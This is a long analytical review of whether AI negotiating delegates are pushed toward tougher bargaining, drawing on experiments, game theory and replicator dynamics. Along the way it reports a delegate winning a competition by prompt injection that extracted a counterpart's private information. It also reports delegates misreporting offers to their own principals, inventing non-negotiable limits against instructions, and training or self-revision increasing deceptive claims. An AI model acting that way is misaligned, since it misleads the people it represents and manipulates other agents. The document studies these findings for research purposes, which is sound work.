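Customers' agents still often deal with people in call centres, so it matters whether people react as these models did. Vaccaro and colleagues also had people negotiate with the competition's delegates, and the people's satisfaction scores correlated with those given by AI counterparts (r = 0.54), a fairly strong match for ratings of this kind. The scores measure how people felt about the negotiation, not how much they conceded.

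Some entrants did well by methods that no human negotiator could use. Clubic reports that one of the most effective delegates used prompt injection, hiding instructions in its messages that induced the other model to reveal private information. This is a kind of deception and doesn't involve holding out for better terms. But a buyer who saw only the results couldn't tell it from hard bargaining, and a market that rewarded those results would spread it just as readily.

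### Delegates bargain harder when their principals take part

The best evidence for the first premise comes from *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026). Its experiment was designed to test whether a delegate behaves differently when its principal is present during the negotiation, not to test that premise. Earlier studies had suggested that people can affect how their human representatives bargain.

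The researchers ran 11,200 negotiations with eight recent models from four vendors. Both sides always used the same model, so neither had an advantage in skill. In the basic version, each delegate read a description of what its principal wanted and then negotiated alone. In the other version, another AI model played the principal for one side. It talked to the delegate beforehand, answered its questions during the negotiation and had to approve the final deal. If the two sides ran out of turns, both got nothing.

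The side with a principal earned 13.7% more on average, and its delegate bargained harder. It opened with a more demanding offer in most games, made smaller concessions, and kept bargaining for longer, making 5.0 offers on average instead of 2.9. Its counterpart was an ordinary delegate acting alone, so the experiment is quite close to the premise of a firmer delegate facing a product now in use.

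The gains varied a great deal between games.

| Game | What the two sides negotiated | Change in payout with a principal present |
|---|---|---|
| Buy-Sell | The price of one item | +35.8% |
| Ultimatum | The division of $100 | +25.9% |
| Service contract | An hourly rate and a contract length | +19.2% |
| Bike sale | The price of a bicycle | +12.4% |
| Car sale | The price of a used car | +1.4% |
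| CaSiNo | Who gets how much food, water and firewood | +1.0% (not significant) |
| Deal or No Deal | Who gets which books, hats and balls | −0.7% (not significant) |

The two games without a gain are the ones where the two sides value several kinds of goods differently and don't know each other's values. A delegate does well in such games partly by finding trades. For example, a tenant might be willing to pay up to $500 to move in early, which would cost the landlord $100. The landlord might be willing to pay up to $600 for a two-year lease, which would cost the tenant $200 in lost flexibility. If they agree to both changes, the tenant is $300 better off and the landlord $500. If the tenant's delegate insisted on the early move but refused the longer lease, it would be asking the landlord to lose $100 for nothing, and the two sides would probably agree to neither change.

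In the MIT competition, too, the cases with several terms were the ones in which warm delegates earned more overall. The two experiments used different models and measured different things, which makes their agreement more informative. The service contract fits this pattern less well, because it covered two terms and the side with a principal still gained 19.2%, with a margin of error almost as large. On the whole, toughness appears to work best when money is the only thing to divide.

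The MIT results on closed deals and on satisfaction fit findings about human negotiators. *Being Tough or Being Nice?* (Hüffmeier et al., 2014), a meta-analysis of negotiations in which people bargained over a fixed amount, found that hard bargaining brought better economic results and soft bargaining left better feelings between the two sides.

### Which kinds of toughness went with better results

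Toughness can't account for all of Pan and colleagues' 13.7% gain, because the principals also gave their delegates information and advice. When the principal was present but answered every question with something like "I'll leave it to you", the gain vanished. When the principal gave real input at the start and then went passive, the gain was 7.0%, about half the full effect. So a delegate earns more when its principal tells it something useful, not merely because someone is watching or has to approve the deal.

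It is somewhat unclear what a delegate learns from hearing its principal, because the delegates acting alone already had their principals' preferences in writing. Perhaps a principal who says "I'm hoping for $60" gives the delegate a target that a list of values doesn't. Pan and colleagues say their experiments don't fully explain the change.

Demanding opening offers correlated moderately with higher payouts (a median of 0.39 across models), which corresponds to about 15% of the variation. For small concessions, the correlation was 0.18, or about 3% of the variation. Part of these correlations could reflect differences between the games, since some may leave more room for both a bold opening and a large gain.

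The third habit was presenting a flexible wish as a fixed limit. For example, one principal called a figure "a strong target, not a hard minimum" and asked the delegate not to invent a stricter one, but the delegate told the other side that the figure was non-negotiable. Delegates did this in 2.9% of negotiations when they acted alone and in 17.4% when a principal was present. The habit had almost no relation to payout. The correlation was 0.08, which means it explained less than 1% of the variation.

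This fits the theory of commitment, since the counterpart in these games couldn't check the claim. An opening offer has more effect because it sets the range in which the two sides haggle. A delegate that asks $90 for a bike and comes down slowly will often settle at a higher price than one that starts at $65, whether or not the counterpart believes it is stubborn.

The principals' presence also led to outright misconduct. In 14.3% of negotiations, the delegate misled its own principal, such as by misreporting an offer or claiming to have sent a counteroffer that it hadn't. One delegate urged its principal to accept a price, claiming the seller wouldn't go lower, though the seller had never said so. Misconduct toward the other side, mostly misstatements about where the negotiation stood, rose from 2.6% to 5.5%.

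None of this misconduct improved the results, so a buyer who mistook false deadlines and invented limits for skilled hard bargaining would be paying for a defect. Some of the misconduct was the opposite of tough, as when the delegate that invented the seller's refusal pressed its own principal to give in. Rates of misconduct toward the principal ranged from 1.6% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 50% for Claude Haiku 4.5, so buyers may be able to avoid most of it by choosing a different model.

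### Why these markets may understate toughness, or overstate it

In Project Deal and Project Swap, colleagues traded things they no longer wanted. The stakes in Project Deal were low, and Anthropic gave each participant $100 to start with. Toughness may have brought no advantage because everyone was being nice.

The example market suggests the opposite, because a tough delegate there gains most against a soft counterpart, and friendly colleagues' delegates should be among the softest. If ruthlessness gained only 0.02 points against them, it might gain less against a business trying to protect its margins.

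But a market with many traders also gives people others to trade with. The ruby had several bidders, so a buyer who refused to pay more than $40 would have lost it to someone else. When a customer negotiates with their only internet provider, both sides have fewer alternatives and therefore more room to hold out. Pan and colleagues' games, in which firmer delegates gained most, also had one buyer and one seller. Competition among traders may explain the weak results in Anthropic's markets better than friendliness does.

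All of these experiments also put the tough instructions in private prompts, so the other side had at most a few messages from which to guess them. In the example market, toughness raises a principal's average gain only when the other side can see it, and otherwise lowers that gain. The experiments therefore tested the version of the premise with the least theoretical support. The results could be quite different for a product known for never going above its stated limit, but no experiment with AI delegates described here has tested one.

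Such a product would probably need more than a sentence in a prompt. Anthropic and OpenAI train their models to be helpful and fairly agreeable, so an instruction to be ruthless conflicts with that training in every message. A vendor could make a delegate more consistently tough by training it directly on the money it saved. Experiments with single encounters can't show whether counterparts who had learned to recognise such a delegate would concede or hang up.

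There is little evidence that telling today's delegates to be aggressive reliably gets better deals. In Project Deal, any benefit was too small to detect, and in Project Swap it was so small that most people would gain more by upgrading the model. The evidence is mixed for negotiations over several terms. Warm delegates earned more in the MIT competition. Firmer delegates gained nothing in the two games about dividing several kinds of goods, but did gain in the service contract negotiation.

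The premise holds up reasonably well when two sides have only a price to settle and neither can easily turn to someone else. In these negotiations, a delegate that opens high and concedes slowly tends to get more from the agents now in use, even when failed deals count as zero. Bill negotiations, which some people in the United States already leave to personal agents, come close to these conditions when switching providers is difficult.

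## How buyers choose a delegate and what vendors learn to build

Bob Lindsey, the retired Houston man whose Muse agent cut his subscription costs, also used it to get a refund. According to the radio report *AI agents can save you money*, Muse noticed that two shirts he had bought for about $70 had since gone on sale. When the shop refused to match the lower price, Muse suggested how to ask for a one-time exception, and Lindsey got $54.11 back. He can't know whether a pushier agent would have got more, or a milder one the same sum at the first attempt.

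A buyer sees the deal a delegate obtained, but almost never the deal another product would have obtained from the same counterpart. This makes it hard to tell which delegates get better results, yet the argument's second premise is that buyers can tell and choose accordingly.

### People who saw both results barely noticed a difference

Project Deal let participants compare results across markets, which ordinary buyers cannot do. After the four markets had run, Anthropic showed people what their agents had bought and sold in each one, without telling them which model had represented them. The stronger model, Opus, had got better prices than the weaker one, Haiku. Participants then rated individual deals from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), and the average was 4.05 for Opus's deals and 4.06 for Haiku's. Opus users were about 0.2 points more satisfied on a seven-point scale,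 a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Twenty-eight people had Opus as their delegate in one of the mixed markets and Haiku in the other. When they ranked the bundles of things they had bought and sold, 17 ranked the bundle from their Opus market higher and 11 the one from their Haiku market. If nobody had any real preference, a split at least that uneven would still turn up about a third of the time. A modest but real preference could also produce the 61% share for Opus, and the sample is too small to tell whether there was one.

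These questions don't quite measure how well an agent bargained. A price that is $3 better can still seem fair to both sides, and someone may prefer a bundle for its contents. Still, people who can't reliably identify a more capable agent when they see the results are unlikely to identify a tougher one from a single internet bill.

In the example market, a delegate of toughness 25 earns its principal 32.8 per meeting against soft counterparts that can see its toughness, while a soft delegate earns 25. Results vary so much between meetings that a buyer would need about 85 negotiations with each delegate to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance threshold. A household that negotiates four bills a year would need more than 40 years to complete that many.

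Buyers can shorten this by pooling their experience in reviews or by relying on figures that vendors publish, in which case their choice depends on what those figures measure.

### A measure that leaves out lost deals

Suppose vendors advertise the average gain on deals that close. In the example market, two soft delegates always reach a deal, and each principal gains 25 on average. If every delegate has toughness 25, only surpluses above 50 lead to a deal. Those surpluses average 75, so each principal gains an average of 37.5 per closed deal. The advertised figure is 50% higher, but half of the negotiations now fail. When those are included, the average gain falls from 25 to 18.75.

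The same measure also misranks individual products. The table shows how delegates do against a counterpart of toughness 25.

| Own toughness | Deals that close | Gain per closed deal | Gain per meeting, failures included |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 18.75 | 14.1 |
| 25 | 50% | 37.5 | 18.75 |
| 50 | 25% | 56.25 | 14.1 |
| 70 | 5% | 71.25 | 3.6 |

A toughness of 25 is the best choice here, and anything higher costs the principal money, even though the gain per closed deal keeps rising. A buyer who compared delegates by gain per closed deal would choose the one that closes one deal in twenty over the soft delegate that earns about four times as much overall.

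This mistake overstates the value of hidden toughness even more. Against a soft counterpart that can't see it, toughness of 25 lowers the principal's true average from 25 to 18.75 but raises the gain per closed deal from 25 to 37.5, because only the larger deals close. Toughness that comes from private instructions would therefore look like a 50% improvement, though it never raises the principal's true average in the example market.

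Some products report a total instead, such as the savings figure from Instinct that Clubic describes. A running total is less misleading than an average over closed deals, because a failed negotiation adds nothing to it. But it still understates what the buyer loses when a negotiation fails. Suppose a seller asks $75 for a bike that is worth $90 to the buyer. One delegate always settles at $65, and another gets the bike for $55 half the time and otherwise loses it. Both save an average of $10 per negotiation off the asking price, but the first delegate's buyer gains $25 each time, while the second's gains an average of $17.50. A tougher delegate that got the bike for $50 half the time would show higher savings than either, but its buyer would still be worse off than the first delegate's.

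### What else people want from a delegate

Buyers may not be looking for the best deal. In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), Zhu, Thain and colleagues had 243 people play three bargaining games in groups of three, trading colored chips that each player valued differently. Each game offered a different kind of help from the same AI model. An adviser recommended a move that the player could change, a coach commented on the player's own plan, and a delegate made the move itself, which the player could not veto. Players could decline the help on any turn.

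When participants were asked which kind they would want in another game, 44% chose the adviser, 19% the delegate and 15% the coach, while 21% wanted none of them. People who preferred the adviser often said it was effective, and many also mentioned control or ease of use. Those who preferred the delegate liked not having to decide.

Groups did best when they had access to the delegate, though the evidence for this is weak. They captured about 8 percentage points more of the possible gains than groups without AI, but the result was no longer statistically significant once Zhu and colleagues corrected for testing three kinds of help. If the effect is real, most people preferred a product other than the one that helped their group most. Some of the benefit also went to players who weren't using the delegate, because it proposed better trades. Buyers who compare products by what they themselves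 gain would not count that benefit.

Buyers also value the time a delegate saves. CBS News describes an executive coach, Megan Roszak, whose agent got $250 back by returning online purchases that she would otherwise have let go. It also saved her about 40 minutes by booking an appointment with her electric company. Neither task required hard bargaining. An agent can recover a lot of money just by making the tedious requests that people skip, so many of the results users are happy with don't show how tough their agent is.

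The wish not to be cheated is harder to classify. Zach Shefska runs CarEdge, a company that negotiates car purchases for its customers. In PYMNTS's *Agentic AI Rewrites the Auto Buying Playbook From Lot to Bot*, he says that car buyers don't necessarily care about getting the best price and mainly don't want to be taken advantage of. He has a service to sell, but the claim is plausible. Such buyers might be content with any price that looks fair, which would weaken the pressure toward toughness. Or they might feel safer with an agent that makes a show of rejecting the first offer, in which case toughness could sell even if it didn't get them a better deal.

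### Firms can run the trial

Unlike a household, a company that negotiates thousands of similar contracts can randomly assign suppliers to a firmer or a softer delegate and count the failures as well as the savings. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* that Walmart already uses automated negotiation to make binding contracts with thousands of its minor suppliers. At that volume, a small pilot could cover the 170 negotiations that would take a household 40 years.

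A good trial would show a firm when tough bargaining helps and when it doesn't, so the second premise is much stronger for firms than for consumers. It still depends on the firm measuring the right outcomes. A purchasing department that judges itself by the discounts in signed contracts ignores the deals that fell through, just like a buyer who looks only at closed deals.

Firms have bought hard-bargaining software before. In the 1990s, American insurers began using Colossus, a program that recommends a settlement range for a claim based on details of the person's injuries and treatment. Each insurer could adjust how the program valued injuries. In October 2010, Allstate agreed to pay $10 million to settle an examination of its use of Colossus by insurance regulators from 45 states. The regulators objected to inconsistencies in how Allstate managed and adjusted the program. The settlement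 did not establish that Allstate had systematically underpaid claimants.

The case partly fits the worry because a firm with a strong interest in paying less adopted software to help decide what to pay. But it doesn't show that tougher software beat milder software in the market. CNN reported in 2007 that most large car insurers had moved to take-it-or-leave-it offers for minor crash injuries since the mid-1990s, and that Allstate had done so on the advice of McKinsey consultants. Managers seem to have chosen the hard line, and the software helped them apply it. Many claimants also weren't the insurer's customers, so they couldn't respond to a low offer by taking their business elsewhere.

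The rent-setting software sold by RealPage offers better evidence that a firm can count its lost deals and still prefer to hold out. One of the software's developers told the news organization ProPublica in 2022 that leasing agents had "too much empathy" compared with a computer. ProPublica also reported that at Camden, a large landlord that adopted the software in the 2000s, tenant turnover rose by about 15 percentage points in 2006 but revenue grew by 7.4%. Camden's chief executive concluded that keeping apartments full was not always the best strategy. The 7.4% is growth in total revenue, so it already accounts for rent lost on empty apartments. However, this is a before-and-after comparison, and rents may have been rising anyway.

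The Justice Department's lawsuit against RealPage suggests another reason why high rents might have been profitable. In August 2024, the department and eight states alleged that competing landlords gave the company confidential data, which its software used to help them align their rents. RealPage agreed to a proposed settlement in November 2025 without admitting wrongdoing. If the allegation is right, landlords gained partly because tenants who refused one high rent found other high rents nearby. Those gains would then be weak evidence that hard bargaining is profitable for a firm whose competitors don't also bargain hard.

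Both products are also famous because they spread widely enough to attract regulators. A company that tried tougher software, lost too much business and dropped it would have left no court record. We therefore can't infer from two successes how often the market rewards this kind of software.

### Switching and copying

Hard bargaining can spread because users switch to delegates that bargain hard, because other vendors copy those delegates, or because a vendor trains its model on the value of the deals it makes. These routes require very different things of buyers.

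Customers switching to a rival is probably the weakest source of pressure toward hard bargaining in consumer products. Muse also shops, tidies users' inboxes and makes phone calls, and its basic version is free. Few people would leave it because a rival gets $5 more off a phone bill. A service that only negotiates is more likely to lose customers this way, since they have little else to judge it by.

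Vendors can copy a rival's delegate without waiting for users to switch, but they may copy the wrong part. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) ran 15,000 negotiations among five leading models. The most successful model opened far above its cost, then made concessions to close the deal. It got the largest share of the surplus and the highest rate of deals. A vendor that copied the high opening offers but not the concessions would do much worse.

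Researchers trained two smaller models to imitate negotiations between copies of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. The training roughly doubled the share of the surplus that the small models won in most of the closed deals. But when selling to GPT-4.1, the larger of the two closed 49.3% of the possible deals, down from 97.3% before the training.

Before imitation, that seller won 39.4% of the surplus in the deals it closed, or about 38% with failed deals counted as zero. After imitation, the sellers' shares ranged from 51% to 68%, but even at 68%, a seller that closes only 49.3% of its deals captures less than 34% overall. A vendor that looked only at closed deals would have shipped the new version and left its users worse off. As a seller, the smaller model clearly gained from imitation, because its share rose from 32.5% to 60.6% while its rate of closing deals fell by only about 10 percentage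 points.

### Training on what wins

A vendor can see the outcomes of all its users' negotiations and train the model to improve them, even if no buyer notices anything. The third premise could therefore hold even where the second fails.

Two experiments show that training or revising agents for competitive success can encourage behavior nobody asked for. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two small open models write sales pitches for electronics from Amazon. Each model wrote competing pitches for each of 1,024 products, 20 simulated customers chose between them, and the researchers trained the model on the pitch that most customers preferred. A second version of the training also taught the model to predict what customers thought of each pitch.

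After training, one of the models, Llama, beat its untrained version in about 56% of comparisons. Real people chose the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases. Misrepresentation of the product rose from 2.28% of pitches to 2.41% with the first training method and 2.60% with the second. The paper's headline 14% rise in deceptive marketing is the increase from 2.28% to 2.60%, about a third of a percentage point. The 6.3% rise in sales quoted beside it came from the first method.

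The second model, Qwen, sold hardly any better after training, but its rate of misrepresentation rose from 0.91% to 1.43% or 1.27%, depending on the method. Training can evidently make a model more dishonest without making it sell much better, which fits Pan and colleagues' finding that negotiating agents' misconduct was unrelated to their payouts. The effects were larger when El and Zou trained the models to write popular social media posts. With the second method, disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79% of Qwen's posts, though it fell from 7.78% to 5.53% of Llama's.

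Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Deception*, let agents rewrite their own instructions but kept the models' weights fixed. The agents competed for contracts in 50 scenarios, and each agent had a private description of its actual capabilities. GPT-4o played the client and chose a winner based only on what the bidders said. Each agent then reviewed the session and revised its instructions once.

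Where the instructions had not mentioned deception, the six models' win rates rose from 2–10% to 20–48%, and the share of sessions with at least one false claim rose from 84–94% to 90–98%. Since nearly every session already contained a false claim, the agents can't have discovered lying through competition. But the share of turns containing a deceptive claim rose for every model (from 64% to 78% for GPT-5).

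Honest agents could win too. When Ying and colleagues steered the revision toward honesty, Gemini won every contract. But honest strategies carried over less well to new situations. In nine unfamiliar scenarios, Qwen's honest version won 67% of the time, while the version steered toward deception won every time.

Both experiments are about deception more than toughness. Neither measured whether an agent would give up deals to get better terms, so they support the third premise only by analogy.

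How hard a delegate bargains depends partly on what its vendor trains it on. Standard chatbot training relies heavily on human ratings, and Liu and colleagues, in their work on multi-buyer markets, argue that raters reward agreeableness over strategic rigor, which should make delegates softer. In an earlier paper, *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), much the same team (Liu, Chen and colleagues) instead trained a mid-sized model on negotiation outcomes, having it buy products from an untrained copy of itself. Its reward was the share of the surplus it captured, with zero for a failed negotiation and a penalty for going over budget.

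The buyer first learned to open with much lower offers, which soon became so low that the sellers kept walking away. Its reward stalled because the occasional bargain no longer made up for the failed deals. It then raised its opening offers and closed more deals. Later in training, it lowered them again but still closed about 90% of deals, which the researchers attributed to better persuasion. If the reward had ignored failed deals, the buyer would have had much less reason to raise its offers.

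In one test, the trained buyer had a budget of $56. It opened at $10, worked up to $30, and then falsely said it could go no higher. The seller accepted.

Across the test products, the trained buyer scored 0.77 out of a possible 1, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.40. Both closed about 92% of their deals, so the trained buyer's advantage against the first seller looks like capability. When GPT-5.4 played the seller, a role in which the trained buyer had never faced it, the trained buyer scored 0.41 and closed 75.0% of its deals. GPT-5.4, buying from the same seller, scored 0.18 and closed 91.4%. The buyer trained on deal value lost many more deals but still did far better for its principal, which is the most direct evidence that training can select for toughness that benefits the principal.

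Training a delegate on the value of its deals doesn't always make it bargain harder. After the imitation stage, Bergemann and colleagues trained their models on a reward that included the value of each deal, and this undid the hard bargaining. As a seller, the larger model went back to closing 99.0% of its deals with GPT-4.1 and got 40.2% of the surplus. Up to three-fifths of the reward in that experiment came from well-formed messages and consistent offers, which may have weakened the incentive to hold out. GPT-4.1 may also have conceded less readily than the small seller in the other experiment.

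Both teams trained against a counterpart that never learned to resist. The closest either team came to a resistant counterpart was a seller that Liu and colleagues instructed to refuse nearly every offer. Against that seller, the trained buyer's score fell to 0.12 and GPT-5.4's fell to roughly zero.

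## How far toughness spreads through a market

Counterparts can become more resistant simply because tough delegates become more common. When buyers switch to a tough delegate, or rival vendors copy it, it negotiates more often with delegates like itself, and the toughness that attracted its users may no longer be an advantage. For example, in *CoopEval* (2026), which tests language models in games where individual and shared interests conflict, some models did well against the initial mix of players but lost out once selection had changed who they were playing against.

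The standard model of how toughness spreads is replicator dynamics, in which strategies that earn more than average become more common. *Hybrid Human-Agent Social Dilemmas in Energy Markets* (2026) gives the rate of change in a strategy's share as x(Π − M), where x is the strategy's share of the population, Π is its average gain and M is the average gain across the whole population. Applying the model to AI delegates assumes that buyers or vendors respond to true average gains, counting failed deals.

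### A moderately tough product takes over

Suppose the example market offers only two products, a soft delegate and one of toughness 25, and that each delegate can see which kind it is facing. Against a soft counterpart, the tough product earns 32.8 per meeting and the soft one earns 25. Against a tough counterpart, the tough product earns 18.75 and the soft one earns 14.1. The choice of product is a prisoner's dilemma, because each principal earns more with the tough product whatever the counterpart uses, but they all earn 18.75 when everyone uses it, instead of 25 when everyone uses the soft one.

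If the tough product starts with 10% of users and users meet at random, its users average 31.4 per meeting, the soft product's users average 23.9, and the market as a whole averages 24.7. If each product's share is multiplied every round by the ratio of its users' average to the market average, the tough product has 12.7% of the market after one round. Starting from 1%, it would reach half the market in about 17 rounds and 99% in about 33.

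The first buyers switch to the tough product to get ahead, but later ones switch to recover part of what they have lost. An early switcher goes from 25 to 32.8. Someone who holds out until nearly everyone else has switched is down to 14.1, and switching only brings them back up to 18.75. These late buyers might much prefer a market with no tough delegates, but they can't get that by choosing a different product.

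### A very tough product takes only part of the market

If the tough product has toughness 50 instead of 25, it still earns more against a soft counterpart than a soft delegate would, 31.25 compared with 25. But two delegates of toughness 50 never reach a deal, because together they insist on 100 and the surplus is at most 100. Their principals get nothing, whereas the principal of a soft delegate facing a tough one gets 6.25.

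This is a Hawk–Dove game. A tough player beats a soft one, but two tough players do worst of all, so a mixture of the two persists. When a tenth of the market is tough, the tough product earns 28.1 and the soft one 23.1, so toughness spreads. When the tough share reaches four-fifths, the tough product earns 6.25 and the soft one 10, so the tough share shrinks. The two earn the same when each has half the market.

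The table shows where the example market settles when the soft product has a single rival.

| Rival's toughness | Rival's gain against a soft delegate | Rival's gain against itself | Soft delegate's gain against the rival | Where the market settles | Average gain there |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 32.8 | 18.75 | 14.1 | All tough | 18.75 |
| 50 | 31.25 | 0 | 6.25 | Half tough | 15.6 |
| 70 | 23.25 | 0 | 2.25 | All soft | 25 |

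A rival with toughness below 40 takes the whole market, one between 40 and about 67 takes part of it, and one above that range dies out because it loses too many deals even against soft counterparts.

Half of all deals fail both in the market where every delegate has toughness 25 and in the market split between toughness 0 and 50. The split market does worse because the deals it loses are bigger. Two delegates of toughness 25 fail to agree only when the surplus is below 50, but two of toughness 50 fail even when it is 99.

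When a market has too much toughness, it declines only if buyers count the negotiations that fail. In the half-and-half market, both products earn 15.6 per meeting, but the tough product earns 62.5 per closed deal and the soft one 20.8. A buyer who saw only the figures for closed deals would think the tough product was three times as good. It would look better at any market share, and if everyone chose by that measure, it would keep spreading until no two delegates could agree on anything. Buyers would presumably notice the problem before then, but it might take them a very long time.

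The analysis so far has assumed that any delegate could meet any other, but in bill negotiations, customers' delegates meet only companies' delegates. *Hybrid Human-Agent Social Dilemmas in Energy Markets* uses a two-population version of replicator dynamics for situations like this. In that version, the even mixture of 0 and 50 is unstable. If slightly more than half of the companies' delegates are tough, customers do better with soft ones, and as customers turn soft, companies gain even more from toughness. The market ends with one side entirely tough, earning 31.25 per meeting, and the other entirely soft, earning 6.25. Companies seem more likely to become the tough side, since one manager can change how a company handles a million accounts.

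### When vendors can choose any level

Real vendors can choose from more than two toughness settings. Suppose two vendors' delegates mostly meet each other, and each vendor in turn picks the best toughness against the other's current product. If one starts at 0, the other replies with 33. The first then moves to 22, the second to 26 and the first to 25, where they stop (figures are rounded). Each reply is a third as far from 25 as the one before. The vendors overshoot and come back because toughness is less useful against a tougher counterpart, so the best reply to a very tough product is a milder one.

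An even split between products of toughness 0 and 50 lasts only as long as nobody sells anything in between. A product of toughness 25 would also win in that market, averaging 20.3 per meeting while the two older products average 15.6. Once it had replaced both, the average would be 18.75, so everyone would be better off than before, even though the new product is fairly tough.

Heifetz and Segev's model also favours moderate toughness. It starts from evidence that owners tend to value a thing more than they would have paid for it, and that negotiators tend to judge what is fair in their own favour. In the model, people with different degrees of bias meet at random to bargain, and the degree that brings the best real payoff becomes more common. A bias can therefore spread even though it looks like a mistake that would leave people worse off.

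The example market shows why selection stops at a moderate level. If every delegate had toughness 40, each principal would average 9 per meeting, and a principal who switched to a delegate of toughness 20 would average 12. The milder delegate gets a smaller share of each deal but closes twice as many. The two effects balance at a toughness of 25.

The level of toughness a market settles at depends on how people trade. Heifetz, Segev and Talley (2004), in *Market Design with Endogenous Preferences*, study which biases emerge when a buyer and a seller can trade only with each other. They find that outside interventions before, during or after a trade can profoundly change the result. We therefore shouldn't expect AI delegates to become equally tough in every market.

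### Delegates that insist on half

The products so far differ only in how much extra they demand. Ellingsen (1997), in *The Evolution of Bargaining Behavior*, considers two kinds of bargainer. Obstinate bargainers demand a fixed share whatever the other side does. Adaptive bargainers recognise the other side's strategy and demand whatever gets them the most against it. An adaptive bargainer accepts 20% from someone who demands 80%, and takes 80% from someone who demands 20%. Two adaptive bargainers split evenly.

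Ellingsen finds that when the size of the surplus is certain, selection favours obstinate bargainers who insist on at least half, and the only lasting outcome is an even split. Greedy bargainers can exploit adaptive ones but get nothing from those who insist on half. Suppose 40% of the population is adaptive and the rest insists on half. Someone who demands nearly everything succeeds in 40% of meetings and averages about 0.4 of the surplus, while everyone else gets 0.5. If 60% were adaptive, the greedy demand would average about 0.6 and would spread. So the even split is safe only while more than half the population insists on it.

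The same idea undoes the prisoner's dilemma in the example market if a third product is added that visibly accepts an even split of the true surplus and refuses anything less. Against a delegate of toughness 25, the new product reaches a deal whenever half the surplus is at least 25. Each principal then averages 18.75, the same as when two delegates of toughness 25 bargain with each other, so the new product is at no disadvantage when it enters a tough market. When two of the new delegates bargain with each other, each principal averages 25, so the product gains share. Once it is common, toughness 25 can return only if plain soft delegates make up more than about 44% of the market.

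Insisting on half the surplus is a kind of toughness, because it risks losing deals that the reservation value would allow. But it causes no breakdowns when both delegates do it. A vendor could build such delegates only if they could work out what half the surplus is, which requires knowing both sides' reservation values. Parties normally keep these private.

### When the surplus is uncertain

With enough uncertainty, Ellingsen's model no longer produces an even split. Adaptive bargainers coexist with greedy obstinate ones, and some negotiations fail. This seems to happen because a fixed demand becomes a liability when the surplus varies, which gives adaptive bargainers an advantage, and their presence then makes greed profitable. In an earlier version of the paper, Ellingsen (1995) summed this up as "flexibility attracts greediness".

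This finding raises a concern about AI delegates, because vendors train them to be flexible. A buying agent that accepts the seller's price as soon as it falls under the budget is close to the adaptive bargainers that greedy ones exploit. If most delegates behave this way, a vendor can sell a greedy delegate that will have many counterparts to exploit.

In the example market, too, toughness causes breakdowns only because the surplus varies from one meeting to the next. If every surplus were 50, two delegates of toughness 25 would always reach a deal, and each principal would get 25, the same as with two soft delegates. Vendors could learn how tough a product could be without losing deals. But when the surplus can be anything from 0 to 100, any fixed level of toughness above zero risks losing some deals.

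Even the certain case depends on whether delegates accept a deal that gives them exactly the minimum they insist on. With a surplus of 50 and two delegates of toughness 25, that is the only deal possible, and they lose the whole surplus if they walk away from it. Poulsen (2004), in *On efficiency, tie-breaking rules and role allocation procedures in evolutionary bargaining*, finds a similar sensitivity in a simple evolutionary model, where the amount of surplus that bargainers waste depends crucially on their tie-breaking rule. Under some rules, they waste all of it as the number of possible demands grows without limit.

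### The even split in simulations

Ellingsen showed that when the size of the surplus is certain, an even split, once established, resists small disturbances. His result doesn't cover how long the split lasts under repeated disturbances. Dawid and Dermietzel tested this in *How Robust is the Equal Split Norm?* (2004) by simulating 100 bargainers over 50,000 periods. Each bargainer either made a fixed demand, in steps of 10% of the surplus, or adapted to the other side. Bargainers occasionally updated their strategy by copying someone more successful, but in 1% of these updates they picked a strategy at random.

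Without adaptive bargainers, nearly everyone soon demanded half and kept doing so, but the even split repeatedly collapsed when adaptive bargainers were present. In one run, it held for more than 20,000 periods while adaptive bargainers gradually replaced those who insisted on half. Nothing selected against this drift, because the two types do equally well when everyone splits evenly. Then random changes produced a few bargainers who demanded the whole surplus. They did extremely well against the adaptive majority and quickly displaced it, which left them nobody to exploit. Almost every negotiation failed, and the even split took nearly 10,000 periods to return.

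A market in AI delegates could drift in the same way. As long as every delegate makes reasonable demands, users gain nothing from one that can refuse unreasonable ones, and vendors have little reason to test for that ability. The market could lose its resistance to greedy delegates without any change in the deals people get.

Stronger selection raised average earnings. Dawid and Dermietzel varied the strength of selection by changing how many others each bargainer could observe before copying the best of them. When bargainers observed only five others, they earned an average of 0.297 per negotiation, out of a possible 0.5; when they observed all 100, they earned 0.46. The even split collapsed more often under strong selection but returned much sooner, because bargainers quickly abandoned failing strategies.

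In these simulations, selection pressure both causes and repairs the harm that people worry about with AI delegates. The repair is faster when bargainers can compare more results. It works because an efficient strategy, insisting on exactly half, is always available to copy. In a market that sells only toughness 0 and 25, better information would only help the tough product take over sooner.

### What a failed negotiation costs

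Little and Zeitzoff (2017), in *A Bargaining Theory of Conflict with Evolutionary Preferences*, study selection in disputes that can end in war, where failed bargaining does the most harm. In their model, actors' taste for conflict can differ from what actually benefits them, and actors who actually do well become more common. Irrational toughness brings better bargains but also more conflict, and the biases that evolve inevitably lead to some conflict. Selection evidently isn't guaranteed to remove toughness altogether, even when failure is very harmful.

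A moderate penalty for failed negotiations can make delegates less tough and still leave everyone worse off. Suppose that in the example market each principal also loses 20 whenever a negotiation fails, perhaps in wasted time or a week without internet. The level of toughness at which vendors stop falls from 25 to 15, and the share of deals that fail drops from 50% to 30%. Principals still average only 16.75, compared with 18.75 without the penalty, because each remaining failure does more harm. If the penalty were 50, no vendor would gain by making a delegate tough, every deal would close, and the average would return to 25.

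How far toughness spreads also depends on how quickly extra toughness raises the risk of breakdown. In Rasmusen's *Back to Bargaining Basics* (2020), two players each choose a level of toughness, and each player's share of the pie is their own toughness divided by the total. In the simplest version, the chance of breakdown is that total divided by 12. Each player's best choice is then 3, so they split the pie evenly when they agree, and half of their negotiations fail.

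Rasmusen then makes the risk of breakdown rise more steeply, by raising the total toughness to a power k and dividing the result by 12 times k. The chance of breakdown in equilibrium is 1/(k + 1), so it falls to a third when k is 2 and to a sixth when k is 5. Both players accept less risk when a little more toughness would increase it sharply than when it would increase it slowly. A company that tolerates increasingly stubborn agents might therefore end up with more failed negotiations than one that ends the call early, provided vendors learn where the limit is.

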